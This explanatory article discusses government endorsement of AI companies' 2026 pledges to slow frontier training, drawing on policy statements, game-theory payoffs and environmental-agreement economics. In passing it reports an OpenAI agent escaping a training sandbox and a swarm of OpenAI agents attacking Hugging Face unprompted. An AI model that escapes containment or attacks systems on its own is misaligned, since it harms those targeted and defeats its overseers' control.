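# Government endorsement of AI companies' pledges to limit frontier training

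## What companies have pledged about frontier training

In 2026, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems said publicly that the technology was advancing faster than their ability to make it safe. Some promised to slow or limit part of their own work, either alone or on condition that rivals join them. No law required these pledges. A government can publicly support such a pledge, say nothing, or deliberately keep its distance, and it is not clear which would make the pledge most likely to hold. The choice matters because some of the people making the pledges say parts of their plans need government help.

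A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and frontier training is the training of models at or beyond that level. Most current frontier models are large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A training run begins with pretraining, a very large computation in which software repeatedly predicts the next piece of an enormous body of text and code and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the errors. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the developer rewards some responses over others.

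Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* explains that a model goes through further training and evaluation between pretraining and public release. A company can therefore postpone a training run, or quietly start one early, while customers see no change in its products. Checking whether the company has kept a pledge about training requires some access to information from inside it.

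### Why a company fears slowing down alone

A developer that slows its training while others carry on expects to lose ground to them. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, escaped from a training sandbox. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later post in which OpenAI's leaders wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they also argued in the post that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are slowing down too. This would be a problem even for a company willing to accept a delay of a few months if its rivals did the same.

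*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that cooperation between laboratories might prevent a "race to the bottom", but that the laboratories worry about antitrust scrutiny if they cooperate. Fortune (2026) notes a similar fear at the national level, the long-held belief that a pause in AI development would give China an advantage.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less pessimistic about acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice spreads through the industry. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. He concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. His evidence is his own experience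 of hiring. A rival seems more likely to copy a testing procedure to attract a few good candidates than to copy a long delay.

### Four kinds of pledge

Pledges about frontier training differ in what is supposed to make a company slow down, and in who can tell whether it has.

A fixed limit is a ceiling that developers name in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual form is the logarithm of perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens (words or fragments of words) it is

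L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's readings on its main evaluation set: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with striking new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. If the logarithm is the natural one, those values correspond to typical probabilities of about 37, 40 and 45 per cent for the correct token. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI does not know what they will be.

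OpenAI's Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a perplexity value they will not pass until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, for example a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no report of any other developer agreeing to this, and notes that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. More seriously, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A ceiling set just past GPT-4's score would have allowed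 most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and would combine perplexity with other measurements.

Under a pause triggered by a danger threshold, a company may keep training until its tests show a specified danger, and then it must stop. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised something of this sort. Anthropic also had a similar promise of its own, which it dropped in February 2026. Amodei still offers a loose version. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. Without a stated test, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has reached the point where it promised to stop.

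Under a conditional pledge, a company limits its training only if named others do the same. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme that can take this form. Each developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who stop related work of their own. The developers then study the capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only once they have met set safety thresholds. Because the others also pause, the developer that finds the problem does not bear the burden alone. The paper describes versions that rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, an auditor shared by several developers, or a legal duty.

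OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, contains an older and odder promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. This promise depends on the rival's lead and character but doesn't require the rival to promise anything in return, so it is not strictly a conditional pledge.

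In pacing checked by outsiders, a company deliberately slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or setting a ceiling in advance. People who do not answer to the company's management check that it does this. The main real example is Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access.

### The employees' letter, July 2026

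In late July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures at the time of writing. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They argued that industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier together.

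The signatories' only request was that the U.S. government support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated. None of them pledged to train more slowly, and the letter sets no date or capability level at which slowing should begin. This probably explains part of the letter's broad support, since people who thought a slowdown premature could still sign. Fortune links the missing tools to the need to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

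The letter's signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. According to a count by Andrew Trask, reprinted by thezvi, 9.8 per cent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google, including DeepMind. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to work that the U.S. government would lead.

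### Amodei's three steps and OpenAI's reply

By September Amodei thought the time had come to pace frontier AI development, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which then help build better ones. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of this, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is the attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents that nobody had asked to attack it. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

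Even people who favour pacing can dispute how much of the acceleration comes from AI building AI. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in its pretraining during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. That concerns one stage of training at one company, so Amodei may still be right about the field as a whole. But if ordinary research and more chips caused most of the acceleration, limiting only self-improvement would slow progress less than he hopes.

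Amodei also explains why he rejected calls for a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong, so nobody could have used the extra time well. Now, he argues, an additional year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

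- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did, and he called on governments to require it of the other frontier companies.
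- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of this, he writes, are "legally challenging, and will require government support".
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, adds that Amodei raised a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as a subject for these talks.

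Only the evaluators required anything of Anthropic in September. But Amodei wanted the industry to do more without waiting for legislation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that laws take time and that companies should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime. He also wanted to keep restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, so that democracies would keep their lead during a slowdown.

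Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier but matched only one promise, the commitment to independent evaluators with employee-like access. He called it a great idea, wrote "we will do the same", and said OpenAI would have more to share soon. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no promises. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan.

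### Part 2: proposals for law and Anthropic's own steps

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, an early outline of a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the essay's five principles in full. The right-hand column of the table below lists, for each principle, the closest thing Anthropic already does without a law requiring it.

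| Principle | What the law would require | Anthropic's nearest voluntary step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments at public release, at the start of frontier training and at the start of internal use; publication of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a public agency or a licensed third party; power for the authorities to block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | Tests models before release, as other major developers do |
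| Embedded evaluators | Near-employee access for independent assessors | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve the next generation; the agency could extend it | Trial of a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety and security standards that rise with capability; power to stop training or deployment if a model falls short | Has postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

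Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. Everything in the middle column requires legislation. He calls Anthropic's own actions "first steps towards voluntarily following this framework", which the company hopes to formalise over time.

The delay is the most tangible of those actions. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November and moved the start to January 2027. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to make the model's behaviour more reliable and to better protect its model weights, which a thief could copy to run the model elsewhere. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied in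 January. Smaller internal experiments are continuing. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving more than 100 others, and now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

For 14 days after training a model that raises the highest level of capability, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable. The company may use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it judges the model safe for internal use. The wait gives researchers a chance to study the new model before it is used to design another. This trial period is less than a quarter as long as even the shorter wait that Amodei would write into law.

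Six weeks is also very little compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that even the proposed legal waiting periods were "too fast" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Lifland (2026) objects more broadly in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary and Amodei says too little about one. Who is right depends on how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody knows. A short delay can still be valuable as a precedent, because a company has now postponed frontier training for safety without waiting for its rivals.

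OpenAI published its own plan on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen after a breach. The plan therefore does not further restrict OpenAI's training at present.

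Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure of capability, but his plan differs from OpenAI's on who decides. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement between laboratories and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei would give public authorities the power to block training. Altman has nonetheless linked common limits to the 2026 White House accord, which bears a president's name. Writing about Pachocki's proposal, he said that the laboratories had already agreed under the accord to set safety standards, and that discussing perplexity could further that aim.

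## Endorsement, silence, distance and opposition

On 14 September 2026 President Trump called the AI companies' warnings "a hoax", as The Straits Times reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Fifteen days later he signed the accord that Altman now cites in support of common limits. Any account of whether the U.S. government endorses pacing therefore has to specify which pledge an official was talking about and whether the government did anything besides talk.

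### Five public stances

A government can take five public stances towards a pledge. From strongest support to open opposition, they are:

- **Co-signing or hosting.** Officials sign the pledge alongside the companies, or gather the companies at an official event to sign it.
- **Public praise.** Someone who can speak for the government calls the pledge a good thing but signs nothing.
- **Silence.** The government takes no public position.
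- **Deliberate distance.** The government does not oppose the pledge but chooses to have nothing to do with it. It may announce this choice or simply act on it.
- **Rejection.** The government says publicly that the companies should not do what they have pledged, or that it wants them to do the opposite.

Co-signing, hosting and praise are all forms of endorsement.

Silence and deliberate distance can look identical from outside, because a ministry that has never discussed a pledge and one that has decided never to mention it both publish nothing. If a company asks for help, however, an undecided ministry might agree, while one that is keeping its distance will decline.

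A person's stance on a pledge can differ from their view of slowing down frontier training. A legislator who wants a legal ban on frontier training may reject a pledge because it is too weak. An official who thinks the danger is imaginary may not object to a company slowing down at its own expense.

### What a government says and what it does

Three kinds of government action matter most to a pledge to limit frontier training. A competition authority can give legal clearance by assuring companies that it will not prosecute them for coordinating. A government can fund verification, for example by employing experts to check whether a company has postponed a training run. It can also threaten legislation. A threat is only words, but unlike praise it changes the consequences a company expects for breaking its promise, if the company believes the law could pass.

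A government can praise a pledge without giving companies the legal help they need to carry it out. Suppose three companies each promise to delay their next training run by three months if the others do. A minister praises them at a press conference. The companies ask the competition authority whether they may compare training schedules and get no reply. Each company can still delay, but its lawyers may forbid the exchange of information that would show whether the others are delaying too.

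Suppose a minister stays silent in public but supports the pledge privately, telephoning each chief executive to urge them to sign. The calls may well persuade the executives, but they do less to reassure them about their rivals, because none of them can know what the minister told the others. The minister can also later deny having made the calls. Private talks about pacing took place in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in July Altman told reporters he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials. His remark shows that a company raised the subject, but not that any official encouraged a slowdown.

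In another case, the technology ministry co-signs a pledge while the competition authority investigates the signatories for agreeing to it. Calling the government neutral would be misleading, because the companies have the ministry's endorsement but could still be fined by the competition authority. They need to know whether the ministry has any power over that authority.

A government can also endorse less than the companies offered. Suppose the companies propose to stop training at a stated danger threshold and let outsiders check that they do, but the government instead hosts a ceremony for a pledge to manage risks responsibly. It has then endorsed the weaker pledge without taking a position on the stronger one. This may even undermine the stronger pledge, since a company that regrets its offer can point to the ceremony and say it has done what the government asked.

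### The Trump administration

The administration had held back frontier models before it rejected calls to slow their development. In June officials spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a model it had released days earlier, because they doubted that its safeguards were secure. They then imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw it (Cai and Haslett, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the think tank Center for American Progress. The think tank calls the arrangement a "secret, de facto licensing system" because the government has not published the framework behind it. These measures restricted the release of finished models and did not slow training, but they show that the administration will block a particular model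 when it considers it dangerous.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took part in the calls with Anthropic about Fable, rejected a pause on 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that his reason leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change his answer.

Trump himself refused on 13 and 14 September, mainly because of competition with China, arguing that "Whoever wins AI, wins." He also did not believe the warnings. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for claims about things that would not happen, and he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a live telephone call that robots would not take over the world. Finally, he thought he already had the means to act. Business Today's *'Don't kill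 the Golden Goose'* quotes posts in which he claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the AI companies and said his administration had already stopped them from doing bad things. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump's claim to have stopped the companies is hard to reconcile with his disbelief in the dangers. If the dangers were imaginary, there would be little for his powers to prevent, and the withdrawal of Fable suggests that some of his officials took at least the nearer dangers seriously. Trump rejected new regulation and a national slowdown, but he did not tell any company in these remarks that it must keep training at full speed.

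David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made that distinction openly on 13 September. He supported companies' decision "to be responsible" if they found their unreleased models frightening enough to slow down, but said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is close to deliberate distance, since it leaves companies free to slow down without government help. But Sacks also attacked Amodei's motives, saying the essay smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals. Vice President JD Vance was milder than Trump or Sacks. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports that he told Americans not to be afraid of AI but acknowledged risks they need to consider. Those remarks neither endorse nor reject a slowdown.

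On 29 September Trump hosted the companies at the White House and signed the 2026 accord with them, calling it "morally binding". This was a strong endorsement, but of a different text from the one Amodei had proposed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does call for outside evaluators, which overlaps with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised. Trump had not changed his position on the pace of development, and he vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump's leadership.

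On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton as saying on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat". The task force was considering requiring companies to report incidents, but Clayton said he did not want to be "holding people back from making these developments". Companies could therefore expect new reporting duties from him, but no support for slowing development.

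The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. Sacks will influence what it learns. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, the science council will study AI risks for the task force, with help from experts including Nobel laureates.

When Amodei outlined a law on 30 November, Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. The objection is weaker because Amodei wrote his outline for companies at or near the frontier, not for those businesses.

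### Congress and the states

Congress had no common position in September. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 14 September 2026) described bipartisan Senate Commerce Committee talks that OpenAI supported. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new laws and "no real enforcement".

*The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collects statements several senators made in late November, after reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, wanted "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now", which closely matches the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that "Congress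 must step up". Both were calling for Congress to act, and neither quoted remark praises a company's pledge.

Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went furthest. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", and in a post quoted in Phillips's *Call Me A Radical* (2026) he demanded "a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence". Sanders and Amodei agree on much of the diagnosis, but Sanders's demand is not support for Anthropic's pledge. He wants to compel the companies to pause, which Amodei opposes. Two days earlier, Amodei had written that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

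A few senators cannot pass a law alone, but their chances of getting one passed have improved. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* attributes the improvement to public concern and sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterm elections.

Some states have already acted. The Center for American Progress reports that state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and that Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Neither step endorses a pledge, but the Illinois law will make part of what companies have promised about outside scrutiny a legal requirement, regardless of the White House's position.

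### Britain

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a very different position from Trump. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI development was approaching a dangerous tipping point. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

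Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier, but his office's statement does not comment on the pledges, mention Anthropic's delay or ask any developer to slow down. It does offer companies practical help with checking the pledges, through independent evaluation by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Burnham also asked companies to be open about risks, and at his request the institute published a letter on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

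Budgets roughly indicate how much verification each government could provide. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at a summit in November 2027, which would be too late if the swarm of AI agents that Amodei fears appears within his timeframe of 6 to 12 months.

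### Who speaks for a government

No single official can commit the whole U.S. government. The president directs the federal agencies, but Congress makes the laws, and state attorneys general answer to neither. A senator has only one vote, and Sacks can advise the president but cannot promise a company anything on the president's behalf. A company should therefore weigh each statement by what the speaker has the power to do and how long they are likely to keep that power. Mills notes that AI safety is gaining attention among Democratic leaders ahead of the 2028 presidential election, so a pledge meant to last several years may still be in effect after the administration that rejected it leaves office.

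Anthropic must decide in January whether to begin pretraining its next model or wait longer. Breaking its pledge would be riskier than Trump's posts suggest, though from those alone the company might conclude that nobody in Washington would mind. Trump's own officials forced it to withdraw Fable, Clayton's recommendations are due soon after the January decision, and a Congress with more Democrats could respond to a broken promise with a stricter law. None of this amounts to a reward for keeping the pledge.

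Mixed signals probably matter less when a company makes a pledge alone. Anthropic announced its delay eleven weeks after Trump's refusal without waiting for permission, much as Sacks had advised. Under a conditional pledge, each company has to guess which officials its rivals take seriously. If one developer expects legislation and is ready to slow down, but another takes Trump at his word and carries on, the condition fails, even if both would have slowed down after a clear signal from Washington. A developer that wants to leave such a pledge can also quote the president as its excuse, and its rivals will struggle to tell whether that is its real reason.

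## How endorsement could help a pledge hold

A government that endorses a pledge might ease each company's doubt that its rivals will slow down too. It might also make a law look more likely if the pledge fails, give companies more to lose by breaking it, and supply people who can check whether companies keep it.

### A game of mutual trust

Suppose each company chooses either to restrain its frontier training or to race. The invented payoffs below combine a company's profits with the benefit it gets from a safer world.

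| | The others restrain | The others race |
|---|---|---|
| **The company restrains** | 10 | 2 |
| **The company races** | 8 | 6 |

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. If every company restrains itself, none wants to race, because a company that races alone gets 8 instead of 10. If every company races, none wants to stop, because a company that restrains itself alone gets 2 instead of 6. Both outcomes are stable, although every company prefers mutual restraint.

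Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that the others will restrain. It can expect

- 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p from restraint, and
- 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p from racing.

A company has reason to restrain itself only if its expected payoff from restraint, 2 + 8p, is at least its expected payoff from racing, 6 + 2p, so p must be at least 2/3. A company that puts p at 0.5 expects 6 from restraint and 7 from racing, so it races. At 0.7, it expects 7.6 from restraint and 7.4 from racing, so it restrains itself. An endorsement that raises p from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore changes the company's choice without changing any payoff.

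A minister's public statement could help a pledge hold because each company knows that its rivals heard it too. If every company expects the others to be reassured, each has a reason to limit its own training. The companies could perhaps achieve this themselves with a joint announcement, so a government's endorsement has to add something, such as wider attention or the suggestion that the government will act if a company breaks the pledge.

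The requirement is stricter when there are several rivals. Suppose there are four, that one racer is enough to spoil the restraint of the rest, and that the company treats their decisions as independent. It then needs to think each rival about 90 per cent likely to restrain itself, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Raising its confidence in each rival from 85 to 92 per cent lifts the chance that all four hold back from about 52 to 72 per cent. But if the company gives one rival only an even chance, p cannot exceed 0.5 however much it trusts the other three, so an endorsement that leaves out one important developer may achieve very little.

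### When racing alone pays best

If the payoff for racing while the others restrain rises from 8 to 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the others do. Even a company that is certain its rivals will restrain will race, because racing yields 12 and restraining yields 10.

Racing now has an expected payoff of 6 + 6p, while restraint still has 2 + 8p. For restraint to match racing, the penalty for breaking the pledge must be at least 4 − 2p. That is 3 if p is 0.5, 2.6 if p is 0.7, and 2 if the company is certain. Trust still helps, but only by reducing the penalty needed.

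A conditional pledge needs a heavier penalty. If the others race, the pledge never takes effect, so the company can race too without breaking a promise. It risks the penalty only when the others restrain themselves. The penalty multiplied by p must therefore be at least 4 − 2p, so the penalty must be at least about 3.7 when p is 0.7 and 6 when p is 0.5.

Government endorsement can make a pledge riskier to break. A chief executive who signs a pledge beside a president and then breaks it embarrasses someone with power over export controls and government contracts. But an official who has celebrated a pledge also looks foolish when it fails, and may prefer not to investigate whether the company is keeping it.

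The less likely a breach is to be discovered, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If the chance of discovery is only one in two, the required penalty doubles from 2.6 to 5.2. A government can make discovery more likely by paying for inspectors or lending the services of an existing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Checking also helps in the original game, where nobody wants to cheat. Suppose an early warning lets a company resume training before it has fallen far behind, so that its payoff from restraining while the others race is 4 instead of 2. The value of p above which restraint is the better choice then drops from 2/3 to 1/2. Inspections can therefore lead a company to restrain itself even if it trusts the others no more than before, which praise cannot do.

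It is hard to tell which of the two games AI companies are playing. OpenAI has complained that a laboratory slowing down alone cannot know what the others are doing. That fits the stag hunt, in which a company that knew the others were holding back would hold back too. But a company that intended to cheat would have reason to make the same complaint. If the first developer to automate AI research would gain a lasting lead, the reward for racing alone could be far above 12, and a minister's praise would do almost nothing without penalties and inspections.

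### Restraint to avert a law

The games so far leave out legislation, the government's strongest instrument. Economists who study pollution have worked out how the prospect of a law can lead firms to restrain themselves. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) model a regulator and a polluter who may reach a voluntary agreement under the threat of legislation. The agreement can save both sides money because the firm has more freedom in how it meets the goal and the regulator has less to administer.

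A company will accept a longer voluntary delay if it thinks a law is more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law would force a company to delay training for six months, and the company thinks the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing if there is no agreement. The expected delay is then 2.4 months. Suppose also that a month of voluntary delay costs the company a fifth less than a month imposed by law, because it can choose the timing. It will then accept a voluntary delay of up to three months. An official who wants the longest expected delay will accept anything above 2.4 months, so the two can agree on a delay between 2.4 and three months. If the chance of a law rises to 75 per cent, that range rises to between 4.5 and about 5.6 months.

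Whether the public benefits from the bargain depends on which side gets better terms and on how good the law would have been. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) examines this problem.

Governments sometimes agree to hold off on legislation in return for an industry pledge. In 1995 Germany's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government signalled in return that it would not introduce an energy tax. The threat of a tax gives industry a reason to keep such a promise only if the government can still introduce one when industry fails. An endorsement that rules out legislation whatever happens removes that reason.

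Some governments are better able than others to make this kind of threat. Delmas and Terlaak, in *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements*, compared cases from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. They found that firms and regulators carried out their agreements where regulators could credibly commit to the goals, and that divided power made such commitment harder. This is discouraging for an American pledge on frontier training, because no single official can promise much on behalf of Congress or the states.

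A threat of government action can work without persuading every firm. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a common emissions target or face a tax. Each firm would prefer that the others make the cuts, but some still find it worthwhile to join and meet the target. This result is less reassuring for AI than for pollution. Firms that cut more than their share of emissions can make up for those that cut nothing, because the harm depends on total emissions. If the danger in AI comes from the most capable model, four developers cannot make up for a fifth that ignores the pledge by slowing their own training further.

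### When a pledge displaces a better law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare firms that fear regulation to an established company trying to keep a competitor out of its market. The competitor in this comparison is the public, which can enter politics and demand a law but finds it hard to organise. Firms can deter a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worth the effort.

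Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the people who might campaign for it, and the campaign would cost them 4. If firms offer voluntary restraint worth 6, a law would add only 4, which is what the campaign would cost, so they would gain nothing by campaigning. They are no worse off, since winning the law would also have left them with 6 after costs.

People who take no part in the campaign, such as foreigners or future generations, may lose, though. Suppose the law would have been worth 20 to them. If the voluntary restraint gives everyone 60 per cent of the law's benefits, they get 12 instead. The pledge has then forestalled a better law, even though the campaigners were right, for their own purposes, to stop. Many of the people a dangerous AI system could harm live outside the country whose voters would have to demand the law.

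Endorsement can make this worse by raising the cost of a campaign. If the government tells lawmakers that the companies have dealt with the problem, a campaign might cost 6 instead of 4. The companies then need to offer restraint worth only 4 to prevent a law, and even the campaigners end up with less.

A government may also endorse a pledge because political opposition has blocked a stronger policy. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) studies programmes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. In Lyon's more general model, these programmes may be weak tools that governments use when opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, rather than a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation, as earlier economists had treated them. In that case, the endorsement does not displace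 the tax, and the fair comparison is with doing nothing.

Some evidence suggests that firms act to avert regulation. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was, and found that firms cut their toxic releases more where it was more likely. This does not show whether the laws they averted would have been better than the voluntary cuts.

### An industry that policed itself

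The models predict that promises without a credible penalty will be weak. Three American programmes from the 1990s offer a partial test, and they differ in how closely the government was involved.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade association, created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, above all after the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. All members had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no pollution targets, and firms assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

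In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether this worked by following 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American manufacturers must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was and compared each facility's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business.

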